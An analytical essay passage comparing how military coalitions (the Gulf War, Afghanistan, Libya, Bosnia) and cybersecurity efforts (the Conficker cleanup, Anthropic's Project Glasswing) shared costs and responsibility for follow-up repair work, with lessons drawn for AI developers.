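| Bosnia, from 1995 | Each state paid for its own forces | None before the bombing; a peace treaty then assigned the tasks | NATO, the UN and other international bodies | Returning about half of the displaced people |

### Who paid for the Gulf War?

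Iraq invaded Kuwait in August 1990, and an American-led coalition had driven the Iraqi army out by the end of February 1991. GAO's *Allied Contributions in Support of Operations Desert Shield and Desert Storm* (1991), a report by the US Congress's auditors, counts 36 countries that sent forces. The allies also pledged about $54 billion towards American costs.

Most of this money had not arrived when the fighting stopped. A White House budget table from the start of March 1991, reproduced in the Los Angeles Times' *PAYING THE COSTS*, shows that the allies had delivered $14.9 billion in cash and goods and still owed $38.6 billion. By mid-November, the allies had delivered 94 per cent of what they had pledged, according to GAO's *Persian Gulf* (1991), although the theory of hold-up suggests that many of them would have stopped paying once the United States had freed Kuwait.

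MEES's *Allied Contributions to the US War Effort Total $53.7bn* (1992), from a newsletter on the oil industry, gives the final sums.

| Contributor | Promised by March 1991 | Paid by May 1992 |
|---|---|---|
| Saudi Arabia | $16.8bn | $16.8bn |
| Kuwait | $16.0bn | $16.0bn |
| Japan | $10.7bn | $10.0bn |
| Germany | $6.6bn | $6.5bn |
| United Arab Emirates | $3.0bn | $4.1bn |
| South Korea | $0.39bn | $0.25bn |

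GAO (1991) explains that Japan and South Korea paid less than the March table shows because of a misunderstanding with the United States about what the pledges covered.

These payments left the United States to cover $7.3 billion, or 12 per cent of a $61 billion bill. That bill includes only what the war added to ordinary military spending, such as extra fuel and ammunition. Conahan (1991), in *Cost of Operation Desert Shield and Desert Storm and Allied Contributions*, told Congress that the total cost could exceed $100 billion, of which the allies had pledged about half. That total includes the cost of forces that the United States would have kept anyway.

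### Why did the allies pay?

Some of the largest contributors were reluctant at first. The Los Angeles Times opinion article *Our Ounce of Prevention Saves the Allies Billions*, published during the build-up to the war, complains that Japan had offered $1 billion and doubled this only after criticism. Germany had refused outright, and one of its officials argued that a mainly American deployment "should be paid for by one nation".

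*Burden-sharing in the Persian Gulf War* (Bennett, Lepgold and Unger, 1994) tests several explanations for what each country gave:

- **Collective action:** the largest state pays most and smaller states free-ride, as Olson and Zeckhauser argued.
- **Balance of threat:** states give more if the enemy endangers them directly.
- **Alliance dependence:** states give more if they rely on the coalition's leader for protection and fear losing it.
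- **Domestic politics:** contributions depend on whether leaders can overcome opposition at home and within their own governments.

Saudi Arabia and Kuwait fit the second explanation easily, since Iraq had occupied Kuwait and could have attacked Saudi Arabia. Japan is more informative. Bennett, Lepgold and Unger report that collective action and balance of threat both wrongly predicted its contribution, while alliance dependence predicted it correctly. Japan relied on American forces for its defence, and the United States was pressing it to pay.

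They consider this only modest support for the theory because Japan was a "most-likely" case. Japan depended so heavily on the United States that a small contribution would have counted strongly against the theory. A theory gains more support when its prediction is weak but correct and its rivals firmly predict the opposite. They found no such case in the coalition.

Allies may also have kept paying after the victory because they depended on the United States, which could still withhold future protection and weapons. In March 1991 the US Senate voted to bar arms sales to allies that failed to pay. A coalition leader that has finished its part of the work may therefore keep some bargaining power if its partners need it for something else.

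### Who took responsibility for Iraq after the war?

The $54 billion was for the war and did not commit anyone to deal with its aftermath. In March 1991, Iraqis rose against their government, which crushed the revolt, and more than a million people fled towards Turkey and Iran. The coalition had no plan for this. American, British and French aircraft began to patrol no-fly zones that kept Iraqi aircraft away from parts of the country. France had withdrawn from both zones by the end of 1998. The coalition had included forces from 36 countries, but only the United States and Britain continued the patrols, its longest task, until 2003.

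UN inspections of Iraq's weapons also ended early. Iraq had accepted them as a condition of the ceasefire but obstructed them, and the inspectors left in December 1998. American investigators concluded in 2004 that Iraq had destroyed its undeclared chemical weapons in 1991. Disarmament had largely worked, but nobody had been able to confirm it, and the doubt helped the United States and Britain argue for the 2003 invasion. An AI developer that repairs a dangerous model but lets nobody verify the repair could leave similar doubt.

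Compensation went much better. The UN Security Council set up a commission that took a share of Iraq's oil income and paid $52.4 billion to about 1.5 million claimants. It made its last payment in 2022, more than 30 years after the war. The responsibility rule was unusually easy to enforce in this case because the Council could take the money before Iraq received it. Coalition members also had little reason to neglect the task, since they were not paying for it.

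GAO reports that other governments pledged about $16.1 billion to Turkey, Jordan, Egypt and other countries that lost trade through the coalition's embargo on Iraq. Several of these countries bordered Iraq or had sent troops, so the coalition needed their cooperation. An AI coalition that shut down a widely used model would also harm businesses that had done nothing wrong, but it might not need their cooperation.

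### What was the lead-nation system in Afghanistan?

The United States and its allies overthrew the Taliban government of Afghanistan in late 2001. The following spring, donor countries set up the lead-nation system, which divided the rebuilding of the country's security institutions into five tasks and put one state in charge of each.

| Task | Lead nation |
|---|---|
| Army | United States |
| Police | Germany |
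| Justice | Italy |
| Counter-narcotics | United Kingdom |
| Disarming militias | Japan |

The lead-nation system seems to address a common cause of neglect, which is that no one takes responsibility for a shared task. An outsider could ask Germany why the police were untrained. But the donors had not agreed how much a lead nation must spend or what result it must achieve, and no one had the authority to replace one that did badly. Naming a leader also gave the other states an excuse to do less.

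Germany, which was responsible for the police, sent a few dozen advisers and concentrated on a long course for police officers in Kabul. The course was thorough but could not produce enough patrol officers for the whole country. In 2003 the United States started its own, much shorter courses alongside Germany's.

The tasks also depended on one another. Arresting a suspect achieves little if no court can try him, or if militias can free him from the court. The result therefore depended more on the weakest effort, as in Varian's weakest-effort rule, than on the sum of efforts. Each lead nation was responsible only for its own part, even though a good army could not make up for a bad justice system.

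Disarmament made the most progress, at least by its own measure. The Japanese-led programme collected weapons from about 63,000 militiamen before it ended in 2006, though many other armed groups remained. It could finish because it had a list of people to disarm and a result that could be counted, while police training and opium control had no natural end.

### What replaced the lead nations?

Donors dropped the system at a conference in London in 2006. The Afghan government formally took the lead and shared a coordinating board with the donors, but in practice the United States took over most of the work on both the army and the police. The US Special Inspector General for Afghanistan Reconstruction (SIGAR), an independent watchdog that Congress created in 2008, describes how the United States went from leading on the army to treating both forces as its own responsibility.

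After 17 years and $83.3 billion of American spending on the Afghan forces, SIGAR found that there was still no single person, agency, country or military service with sole responsibility for overseeing the help they received. The work was now divided among dozens of American offices as well as among states. SIGAR also found some benefits in dividing the work, so this case is not an argument for giving every task to one organisation.

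SIGAR (2017) adds that the American government was not prepared to build these forces at the start and had no body to coordinate the programmes. The force it designed could not secure the whole country, especially as the threat grew after coalition troops began to leave.

The US Defense Department pushed to quickly enlarge the Afghan police from 62,000 to more than 120,000 and rushed poorly trained auxiliaries to the front, according to *Police in Conflict*, Homeland Security Today's summary of a SIGAR report. Air & Space Forces Magazine reports that trainers halved the length of courses. In 2020, the Afghan army still had to replace nearly a quarter of its soldiers each year.

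Governments that wanted to leave had a reason to accept such numbers, because the coalition had made the growth of the Afghan forces a condition for bringing its own troops home. In 2014 the American commander, General Joseph Dunford, warned the Senate that the Afghan forces would begin to deteriorate once the coalition withdrew. They collapsed in August 2021, as the last American troops were leaving. AI developers would face a similar conflict of interest if they could stop paying for monitoring by declaring a repair complete.

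Some of the police work succeeded. American drug-enforcement and FBI agents worked inside specialist Afghan police units, and the Homeland Security Today summary calls this a best practice. The advisers had done the same job at home and stayed with the people they were teaching. If a company is damaged, an AI coalition could likewise lend it engineers who have repaired similar systems, instead of sending general guidance.

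The United States had spent about $145 billion on follow-up work in Afghanistan by 2021, so the simple theory of under-provision does not fit this case. Defense One (2025) reports that SIGAR put losses to waste, fraud and abuse at $26 billion to $29 billion, nearly a fifth of that sum. The United States also spent $7.3 billion on fighting the drug trade, but in 2018 Afghanistan was still the world's largest supplier of opium. More spending alone would probably not have fixed these problems. SIGAR's job was to look for failures, so its reports cover them more than the clinics and schools that worked. But the collapse of 2021 bears out its main judgement of the army and police.

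### Did Britain neglect Libya after 2011?

In March 2011, British, French and American forces began bombing Libya under a UN mandate to protect civilians from Muammar Gaddafi's government. NATO soon took command. Every NATO member approved the mission, but in June the US defence secretary, Robert Gates, complained that fewer than half were taking part. Each participating country paid for its own forces. Rebels killed Gaddafi in October, and NATO ended the operation within days.

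*Libya* (2016), a report by the British parliament's Foreign Affairs Committee, compares the about £320 million Britain spent on the military campaign with the about £25 million it spent on reconstruction. The committee held the prime minister, David Cameron, "ultimately responsible" for the lack of a coherent strategy.

The ratio is a poor measure of neglect because bombing costs far more than advice on elections or public finance. Libya also has Africa's largest proven oil reserves and needed money less than most countries do after a war. Britain's Foreign and Commonwealth Office said in evidence that the rebels' National Transitional Council wanted technical assistance and "not aid".

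Britain did plan for the aftermath. Within a month of the first air strikes, diplomats formed a group to coordinate policy. A British-led team visited Libya in May and June, while the bombing continued, and its report contributed to the Council's stabilisation plan. This was more preparation than the coalition had made for the aftermath in Iraq or Afghanistan at the same stage. But the plan made Libyans responsible for the work and the UN responsible for coordinating it, so no outside state had a large task of its own.

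The help that followed was small. The evidence from the Foreign and Commonwealth Office allows a comparison of what Britain planned and what it delivered:

| Work | Planned or offered | Delivered |
|---|---|---|
| Advising the armed forces | As the Libyan authorities requested | A team of six, later 32 |
| Training soldiers in Britain | Up to 2,000 | A first group of 328, sent home early after disciplinary problems |
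| Security and justice programme | £62.5 million over three and a half years | First phase only |
| Bomb-disposal school | A contractor hired in 2014 | Never opened, because the contractor could not safely travel |

Libya had agreed to pay for the soldiers' training, and Britain was still trying to recover the money in 2015. Most of the other work was meant to make Libya safer, but it stopped because the country had become too dangerous. Britain suspended operations at its embassy in August 2014, when rival Libyan forces were fighting for control of the capital. Help in the first months might have prevented this, but the large security programme began only in 2013.

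Other countries also expected someone else to act. Barack Obama told *The Atlantic* in 2016 that he had "more faith in the Europeans" to invest in the follow-up, because Libya was so close to them. European governments had a strong private interest in doing so, since they later faced the migration and terrorism that came with Libya's collapse. But they did not make a large effort in 2011, when these problems were still uncertain.

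### Would Libyans have accepted more help?

The strongest defence of the coalition is that the Libyan authorities did not want foreign troops. The Security Council's mandate ruled out a foreign occupation force, and the UN's planner, Ian Martin, reported in August 2011 that the Libyans wanted no military deployment by the UN or anyone else. Oliver Miles, a former British ambassador to Libya, told the Foreign Affairs Committee that any attempt to organise the Libyans "would have ended in tears much sooner".

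Libya's refusal of foreign troops explains why no large peacekeeping force arrived. It explains less well why work that Libyans did want, such as security advice, started slowly. The transitional council also barely controlled the country it spoke for. Militias that had fought Gaddafi kept their weapons and could ignore the council's decisions. The coalition could respect the council's wishes and still expect the council to be unable to disarm the militias.

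The failure to secure Libya's weapons is the hardest part of the record to excuse. Some went to militias, and smugglers took others to North and West Africa and the Middle East, so the intervention also harmed countries that had no say in it. The British government maintained that Britain, the UN and NATO had acted to track and secure the weapons. Wired-Gov's *Government 'unwilling' to learn the lessons of Libya interventions* (2016) contrasts this with the testimony of Lord Richards, the head of the British armed forces at the time, who could not remember Britain "doing anything" about them. British advisers later helped to build five temporary weapons stores under the programme that began in 2013.

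In its full reply, which the Foreign Affairs Committee published in November 2016, the government accepted many of the recommendations about Libya after Gaddafi. But it rejected the criticism of the intervention itself and argued that military action had "undoubtedly" saved civilian lives, according to Daily Monitor's *British government defends its role in Libya campaign*. The bombing may have prevented a massacre in Benghazi even though the coalition handled the aftermath badly. The committee's chairman, Crispin Blunt, accepted that Britain had first acted to protect civilians, but said it had not understood what would follow.

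### Was Bosnia different?

Coalitions neglected follow-up work in Iraq, Afghanistan and Libya, but not in Bosnia. NATO bombed Bosnian Serb forces in August and September 1995, and the parties to the war agreed on peace at Dayton, Ohio, that November. NATO then led about 60,000 troops into a country of fewer than four million people.

The Dayton agreement gave the main tasks to named bodies. NATO separated the armies, the UN's refugee agency planned the return of displaced people, a UN mission advised the police, and a European security organisation supervised elections. A new official, the High Representative, coordinated the civilian work. At first this official had little power and could not command the NATO troops, a weakness similar to that of the lead-nation system. In December 1997, the governments overseeing the agreement let him impose laws and dismiss officials who obstructed it.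 Nobody in Afghanistan had comparable power over the five lead nations or over Afghan officials.

The effort also continued for years. American leaders had promised that their troops would be home within a year, but NATO stayed until 2004, when the European Union took over with a smaller force. War has not resumed, but the results are mixed because only about a million of the more than two million displaced people had returned by 2004, and ethnic divisions continue to paralyse the government.

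*America's Role in Nation-Building* (Dobbins and colleagues, 2003), from the research organisation RAND, compares Bosnia with six other American-led operations, including those in Germany and Japan after 1945. Bosnia had about 19 foreign soldiers for every 1,000 inhabitants, while Afghanistan had fewer than one in the early years. *Falling Short* (Waldman, 2008), written for a group of aid agencies, reports that aid in the first two years was $679 per person in Bosnia and $57 in Afghanistan. Dobbins and colleagues conclude that success depended more on the money, troops and time committed than on local culture or wealth.

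The timing of that effort may also matter. Spending in Afghanistan later rose far above its early level, but by then the Taliban had regrouped. If timing explains the difference, a modest sum in the first months of follow-up work could achieve more than a much larger one years later. Seven cases are too few to establish this, and the RAND study was published when the rebuilding of Afghanistan had barely begun.

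### What can three wars show about cause?

The cases can refute sweeping claims. The Gulf War contributors paid most of what they owed after the victory, so partners don't always stop paying once they have what they wanted. The coalition in Afghanistan spent a great deal on follow-up work and still failed, and the coalition in Libya drew up a plan in good time but then did little.

These cases cannot show how much any single cause contributed. Afghanistan had widespread corruption, a poor economy and an enemy that could shelter in Pakistan as well as divided responsibility, so a better division of tasks might have changed the outcome only a little. Bosnia had more coalition troops than Libya, but its armies were also exhausted and their leaders had signed a peace agreement, so comparing the two countries cannot isolate the effect of troop numbers.

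Governments also choose where to send troops, and if they mainly choose places where peace is likely to hold, the troops will appear more effective than they are. In *Does Peacekeeping Work?* (2008), Fortna examined this problem across many civil wars and found that peacekeepers tended to go to the harder cases. After allowing for this, she found that peace lasted longer where they were present. This is better evidence for the value of follow-up work than any single war, but it doesn't show which way of sharing the costs works best.

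Nobody can observe what would have happened otherwise, or test Miles's claim that a larger effort in Libya would have failed sooner, or the opposite claim that a few thousand peacekeepers would have saved the country. Records of decisions can help a little. They can show, for example, whether officials rejected a proposal because of its cost or because the Libyans objected, but not whether it would have worked.

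### How do AI developers differ from armies?

AI developers will probably find follow-up work easier to sustain than armies do. An army that stays abroad loses soldiers, and voters at home may demand that it leave. Monitoring a model is tedious and costs money, but it rarely endangers the staff who do it. Software fixes are also easy to copy, whereas the coalition in Afghanistan had to train each police officer separately.

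AI companies are rivals, as military allies mostly are not, and this is a reason against copying the lead-nation model. If an AI coalition put one company in charge of retesting and another in charge of monitoring, each would have some power over its rivals. The coalition would need an outsider who could inspect the work and reassign a task, and a rule that no company leads on checking its own models or those of a close competitor.

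Japan helped pay for the Gulf War partly because it relied on American protection. No AI developer protects another in this way, but some rent computing power from a competitor. Anthropic, for example, trains and runs models on Google's chips, which could let Google press it to pay. Google could also use that pressure for its own commercial interests, and it couldn't apply it to developers that own their computers. A company's dependence would therefore be a poor guide to its fair share.

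Consent could be an even greater obstacle for developers than it was in Libya. A developer needs the owner's permission to repair a damaged system, whereas an army can enter a country against its government's wishes. The owner may have good reasons to refuse, because repairs would give a competitor, or the company that had just harmed it, access to confidential data. The owner might more readily accept money to hire its own experts, much as the Libyan council preferred technical help to foreign troops.

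## What happened when security coalitions left the repairs to others?

Cybersecurity coalitions rarely own the computers and software they want to repair. In 2009 a group of companies and volunteers cut a computer worm called Conficker off from its makers, but the owners of the infected machines had to clean them, and many never noticed the infection. In 2026 Anthropic and its partners used an AI model to find thousands of flaws in widely used software, and volunteers were responsible for many of the repairs.

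### How did the working group stop Conficker?

Conficker was a worm, a malicious program that spreads from one computer to another by itself. It infected computers through a flaw in Microsoft Windows. Microsoft released a patch, an update that fixed the flaw, on 23 October 2008, and the worm appeared on 21 November. The Rendon Group's *Conficker Working Group* (2011), a study that the US Department of Homeland Security commissioned, cites an estimate that 30 per cent of Windows computers still lacked the patch in January 2009.

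Conficker joined the infected computers into a botnet, a network of machines that someone can control without their owners' knowledge. To receive orders, each machine generated 250 random-looking domain names every day and tried to contact them. Conficker's makers could work out the names in advance, so they only had to register one and leave instructions there, while the defenders had to block all 250.

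Researchers worked out how the worm generated its list of domain names, and the defenders registered the names first or asked the registries to block them. They directed many of the names to a sinkhole, a set of servers that log each infected machine's attempt to connect but send it no commands. This was a weakest-effort task, since one missed name could undo a day's work. The worm's makers responded with a version that generated 50,000 names a day across the domains of more than 100 countries. The group had less than three weeks to prepare and still blocked most of the names.

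*Post-Mortem of a Zombie* (Asghari, Ciere and van Eeten, 2015) reports that small errors by the Conficker Working Group in March 2009 let the botnet's makers reach part of it and update it. In April, some of the updated machines began offering their owners fake antivirus software for $50 to $100, and nearly a million people bought it. But the makers never regained control of most of the botnet, and they later abandoned it.

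The group included Microsoft, antivirus companies, academic researchers, domain registries and ICANN, which coordinates the internet's naming system. According to the Rendon Group, the coalition had no official sponsor and relied on volunteers with limited time. Microsoft offered $250,000, but only as a reward for information leading to the makers' arrest. Members later recommended that future groups hire two or three staff, rotate duties and prepare for a long effort so that people don't burn out.

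Almost everyone the Rendon Group interviewed thought the blocking had succeeded. Members called their inability to clean the infected computers their biggest failure. They said they should have paid more attention to cleanup from the start and worked more closely with internet providers.

The group kept up the tedious work of blocking names for years, so fatigue alone doesn't explain the failure. It could block names with the registries' help, but cleaning the infected machines required millions of owners to act. Conficker turned off Windows updates and blocked security websites, so many machines could not repair themselves. An owner might notice nothing, since a botnet mostly harms other people. Internet providers could identify the affected customers, but they would have had to pay for the calls and support while most of the benefit went to others.

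### How quickly did owners clean their machines?

Asghari and colleagues measured the cleanup using the sinkhole's records from 62 countries between February 2009 and September 2014. The records suited this purpose unusually well because the makers had lost control and given up, so the decline in infections mostly reflected how fast people were cleaning or replacing their computers.

The records list internet addresses, not computers. A German provider typically gave each customer a new address every day, while a Dutch customer could keep the same one for months. A weekly count would therefore have made Germany look far more infected than it was. The researchers instead counted the different addresses that appeared each hour. This missed computers that were switched off, but it did not distort the rate of decline. They also divided the counts by the number of broadband subscribers and removed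 sudden drops from times when the sinkhole's servers failed.

In each country, infections rose, levelled off and then fell by a roughly constant percentage. The researchers described the last phase with the formula

*bots(t) = H e^(−γ(t − T))*,

where *H* is the number of infections at the peak, *T* is the week of the peak and *γ* is the rate of decline. The median *γ* was 0.009 a week. After 52 weeks, *e* raised to the power −0.468, or about 63 per cent, of the infections remained, so the botnet shrank by 37 per cent a year. The slowest countries managed about 23 per cent and the fastest more than 50 per cent.

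Infections peaked in most countries around the end of 2010. At the median rate of decline, half of them disappear in about a year and a half, but removing nine-tenths takes almost five years. Nearly a million machines were still infected six years after the group cut off the worm's makers.

Several countries had set up national centres to speed up this work, including Germany, Japan, Australia, South Korea, Ireland and the Netherlands. The centres typically collected data on infections, told internet providers which customers were affected and offered help with cleaning. Asghari and colleagues found that the centres had no visible effect on how fast infections grew, how high they peaked or how quickly they fell. A test comparing the rates of decline gave a p-value of 0.54, so chance alone would produce a difference at least this large more than half the time.

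The centres may still have helped. Few countries had one, so the test could have missed a moderate effect. Staff at the German centre also said that much of the country's response to Conficker came before the centre opened in 2010.

The centres had been looking at the right networks, since most infected machines were on those of consumer internet providers. Participants in Germany and the Netherlands said they had passed the Conficker data on to those providers. The providers may have ignored it because they thought a botnet without a master was harmless.

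If so, they were probably wrong, because a machine infected with Conficker was open to other attacks too. About 1.9 million addresses appeared in the records of GameoverZeus, a newer and more dangerous botnet, and 15 per cent of them also appeared in Conficker's records. A stricter day-by-day comparison reduced the overlap to 6 per cent, which is still high for two unrelated infections.

National conditions explained much more about how widely the worm spread. At the peak, countries with a lot of unlicensed software had about 5.5 times as many infections per user of a vulnerable Windows version as countries with little. People with unlicensed copies often turn off automatic updates for fear of losing the software. The level of unlicensed software and a country's general level of digital development together accounted for 78 per cent of the variation in peak infections. They explained less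 about the cleanup. In many countries the number of Conficker infections fell even more slowly than the use of old Windows versions, so the owners of infected machines seem to have been slower than average to buy new ones.

### Was full cleanup ever realistic?

Some members of the working group told the Rendon Group that cleaning every machine may never have been realistic. Two North American internet providers told Asghari and colleagues that some customers ignored repeated warnings and others caught the worm again soon after removing it. The last infected machines are also the hardest to reach, and at some point the cost of finding another one exceeds the harm it could do.

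This excuses a coalition for falling short of complete success, but not for working slowly. If infections fall by 37 per cent a year, about 15 per cent remain after four years, compared with about 6 per cent if they fall by 50 per cent a year, as in the fastest countries. In Finland, the government and the main providers have run a joint cleanup scheme since 2005. Infection rates there were consistently low, although other national differences may also have helped.

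An AI developer that runs a model on its own servers has an easier task, because it can repair the model for every user at once. Repairing models that people download and run themselves is more like dealing with Conficker, since a repair protects only those who install it.

### What did Project Glasswing pay for?

Anthropic launched Project Glasswing on 7 April 2026. Its unreleased model, Claude Mythos Preview, was better than all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting software flaws, and the company expected other developers to have similar models soon. The project gave defenders a chance to find the flaws first.

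Anthropic's launch announcement, *Project Glasswing* (2026), names 11 partners: Amazon Web Services, Apple, Broadcom, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Google, JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation, Microsoft, Nvidia and Palo Alto Networks. More than 40 other organisations received access to the model. The project resembles an AI safety coalition more closely than the Conficker group did, because it includes rival AI developers. But Anthropic alone supplied the model and decided who could use it.

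Anthropic promised up to $100 million in credits for using the model and gave $4 million in cash. Of the cash, $2.5 million went to Alpha-Omega and the Open Source Security Foundation, two security programmes at the Linux Foundation, and $1.5 million went to the Apache Software Foundation. Cash made up less than 4 per cent of the package, although credits can be worth less to recipients than their list price. Recipients can use the credits to find flaws and draft repairs, but they need cash to pay people to check that the repairs don't break anything else.

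A few weeks earlier, the Linux Foundation (2026) had announced $12.5 million in grants to the same two programmes from Anthropic, AWS, GitHub, Google, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and OpenAI. AWS said its share was $2.5 million. Microsoft owns GitHub and Google owns DeepMind, so there were five separate corporate donors, and equal shares would have been $2.5 million each. Anthropic said in April that it had given these programmes the same amount, so the two announcements may describe the same gift, and adding them could count it twice.

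In June about 150 more organisations from more than 15 countries joined the project, including suppliers of power, water and healthcare. According to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), the company also planned to gradually shift its support from finding flaws to disclosing them, fixing them and getting the patches installed. In August it set up the $35 million Defender Advantage Fund for organisations that help repair and strengthen open-source software. This money also takes the form of credits, and Anthropic promises to name the first recipients later (*Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders*, 2026).

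In October Anthropic moved Glasswing's members into a wider programme that gives approved security teams access to its models. Two days later it announced a "long-term commitment" to securing important systems. In that announcement, Anthropic (2026) said that Glasswing's partners had found many flaws but conceded that the project had not yet reduced cyber risk enough.

### How many of the flaws have been fixed?

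The flaws belong to two groups that are easy to confuse. One group is the flaws that Glasswing's partners found in their own products. In the first month they found more than 10,000 serious ones (of high or critical severity), according to Anthropic's progress report of 22 May, *Project Glasswing* (2026). The report gives no total for how many of these the partners had fixed, but it includes some examples. Cloudflare found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them serious, and Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser while testing the model.

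Anthropic also searched more than 1,000 open-source projects for flaws itself. Anyone can read, use and change open-source software for free, and volunteers often maintain it. Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* sets out the company's rules for reporting the flaws it finds, and its public dashboard tracks them from discovery to repair.

The dashboard's figures change, but Coopersmith (2026) copied the May counts to a public mailing list in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*. The table combines those counts with figures from the progress report and the November update by Anthropic (2026).

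| Stage for open-source flaws | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Possible flaws found by the model | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by people | 1,752 (only those the model rated as serious) | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real | 1,587 (of those 1,752) | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Patched by maintainers | 97 | 629 |
| Installed by users | Not measured | Not measured |

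The largest drop in the number of flaws comes before maintainers hear about them. Six outside security firms try to reproduce each flaw and judge how serious it is, but by November they had reviewed only a sixth of the flaws. About 94 per cent of those they reviewed were real. Of the 6,009 flaws the firms had confirmed, Anthropic had reported 1,862. Some of the rest were duplicates or already known, and Anthropic says limited capacity has delayed many more.

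It sent another 3,225 reports to maintainers without an independent check, in some cases because the maintainers had asked for them. So the total reported can exceed the number reviewed, and maintainers had to do the first human check on most of the reports.

After a project fixes a flaw, users still have to install the fix. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) counts a flaw as patched once a fix has "landed" in the project's code, and nobody has published a figure for how many users have installed the fixes. Conficker spread through a flaw that Microsoft had already patched, and the encryption weaknesses of December 2026 will also stay dangerous until organisations upgrade their own systems. Pat Opet, the head of information security at JPMorganChase, has called for measuring success by "patch deployment, not patch publication".

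Outsiders can verify only part of this record. In June the security company VulnCheck noticed that Anthropic claimed 88 published advisories, which are public notices about a flaw, while its ledger showed only 27 fixed flaws. The claim could still be correct, because Anthropic withholds the details of each flaw until a waiting period ends. Until then, it publishes a digital fingerprint of its description of the flaw, so anyone can later check whether Anthropic has altered the description.

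### Do low patch rates show neglect or only delay?

By 22 May, maintainers had patched 6 per cent of the flaws that Anthropic had reported. Anthropic gave three reasons for the low figure. Many reports were still within the 90 days that finders usually allow before they publish a flaw. Some maintainers fix flaws without announcing it, so the company was probably missing some patches. The maintainers were also overloaded.

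The first reason was good in May, but it no longer applies to those reports. By 2 November, even the newest of them was 164 days old. Even if all 629 patches made by then were for flaws reported by 22 May, 967 of the 1,596 flaws, or 61 per cent, would still be unpatched.

The true share could be lower, because some reports were false alarms and the May total may also include duplicates. Anthropic found many duplicates before the November update and stopped counting them. If 30 per cent of the May reports were duplicates and a tenth of the rest were wrong, about 1,005 real flaws would remain, and at least 376 of them, or 37 per cent, would still have no known patch. The unpatched number is probably higher, because maintainers must have spent some effort on flaws reported after May. Normal delay could explain the whole backlog only if Anthropic had missed hundreds of fixes.

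The backlog also tripled between May and November, from about 1,500 unpatched reports to about 4,460. In that time the number of reports rose by 3,491 and the number of patches by 532, or more than six new reports for every patch. A fixed delay alone would not explain this, because patches would eventually arrive about as fast as reports had some months before.

Some minor flaws may not be worth repairing, so an unpatched flaw has not necessarily been neglected. Maintainers seem to patch the worst flaws first, though most of the serious ones were still open in May. By then they had patched 75 of about 530 serious flaws, or 14 per cent, but only 2 per cent of the others.

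A rough calculation suggests that many of the remaining repairs are worth their cost. If each took a skilled engineer three days at $1,000 a day, fixing all 4,460 would cost about $13 million. The progress report describes one flaw, since patched, in wolfSSL, encryption software that billions of devices use. It would have let an attacker set up a fake bank website that looked genuine to users. Fixing a few flaws of that kind could justify the full $13 million, but no single user of the software gains enough to pay it alone.

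Even if every user were willing to pay, money would not clear the backlog immediately, because few people know a given project's code well enough to change it safely. When the Linux Foundation announced its grants in March, Greg Kroah-Hartman, a leading developer of the Linux operating system, said that funding alone would not solve the problem.

Repairs go faster when the people who find a flaw also own the code. Customers of Claude Security, a commercial tool from Anthropic, patched more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks. Anthropic attributes the faster pace largely to companies fixing their own code, while open-source projects usually depend on volunteers. This fits the theory that people do follow-up work when they benefit from it privately. The comparison isn't controlled, though, since these customers chose to buy a repair tool and their flaws may have been easier to fix.

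People who find flaws in others' software can also do some of the repairs. In a project that OpenAI supports, the security company Trail of Bits checks the flaws that AI models find and then helps maintainers fix them. Trail of Bits' *Introducing Patch the Planet* (2026) reports 64 proposed code changes across 19 projects in the first week. Maintainers still have to approve each change, but they receive a proposed repair along with a description of the problem.

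The evidence therefore suggests that at least some of the outstanding repairs are under-provided, though not all of them. The share depends on how many of the open flaws are serious and how many fixes Anthropic has missed.

### Should finders slow down?

Several maintainers told Anthropic in the spring that they had no capacity to spare, and some asked it to report flaws more slowly to give them time to design patches. According to the trade magazine Infosecurity, the team behind OpenSSL, another widely used encryption tool, used to receive about nine security reports and enquiries a month and was receiving about 70 by August. Linus Torvalds, who created Linux, called its private security mailing list "almost entirely unmanageable" because different researchers were using the same AI tools to report the same flaws.

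The quality of the reports has improved. Daniel Stenberg, who leads the data-transfer tool cURL, stopped paying rewards for reported flaws in January 2026 because so many of the reports were worthless. By the summer he and others had begun to see the value of AI tools for finding flaws. In one respect, better reports create more work for maintainers, who can quickly throw away a worthless report but have to act on a real one. Sorting duplicates also takes up maintainers' time rather than finders', so finders have little reason to check whether someone else has already reported a flaw.

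Suppose a project can repair five flaws a month but receives 20 reports a month. After three months it has made 15 repairs, 45 flaws are still open, and the first reports have reached their 90-day deadline. If the finder had sent only the five most serious flaws each month, the project would have made just as many repairs without having to sort the rest or face deadlines it couldn't meet.

The other 45 flaws would still exist, and an attacker with a similar model could find them without the maintainers knowing about them. Holding back a report is therefore riskier and harder to defend the more serious the flaw is. It also requires the finder to judge severity well. When the outside firms reviewed 1,752 flaws that Anthropic's model had rated as serious, they agreed with that rating for only 62 per cent.

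In October Anthropic tried to let maintainers make the choice. *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (Anthropic, 2026) announces free, regular scans for projects that sign up. The company says it cannot check everything its models find. Kovacs (2026), in *Anthropic Fast-Tracks AI Bug Reports to OSS Maintainers*, adds that nobody reviews these reports before the maintainers receive them.

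The service thus moves the work of checking reports from Anthropic to the maintainers who agree to do it. They might welcome this if the reports are as reliable as those the outside firms have reviewed, of which only about one in 17 was false. But projects with no time to read reports are unlikely to sign up, and they may need help the most.

### Who repairs software that nobody maintains?

Some projects have no maintainer to ask for a fix. Christopher Robinson of the Open Source Security Foundation told Infosecurity that between 16 and 40 per cent of open-source projects are abandoned or retired but still in use. A flaw in one of them will stay unfixed until someone else takes responsibility for it.

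Akrites, which the Linux Foundation (2026) announced in June, is meant to do this for the most important software. Its 19 founding members include Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia and OpenAI, as well as banks and telecoms companies that depend on the code. A shared team collects reports, removes duplicates and works with maintainers on fixes. If critical software has no active maintainer, Akrites promises to act as "maintainer of last resort" and repair the latest version itself.

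According to Infosecurity, each member must lend between one and ten engineers and pay a fee that depends on which of three membership levels it chooses. This requirement binds members more firmly than a donation would, but the engineers' value depends on whom each member sends.

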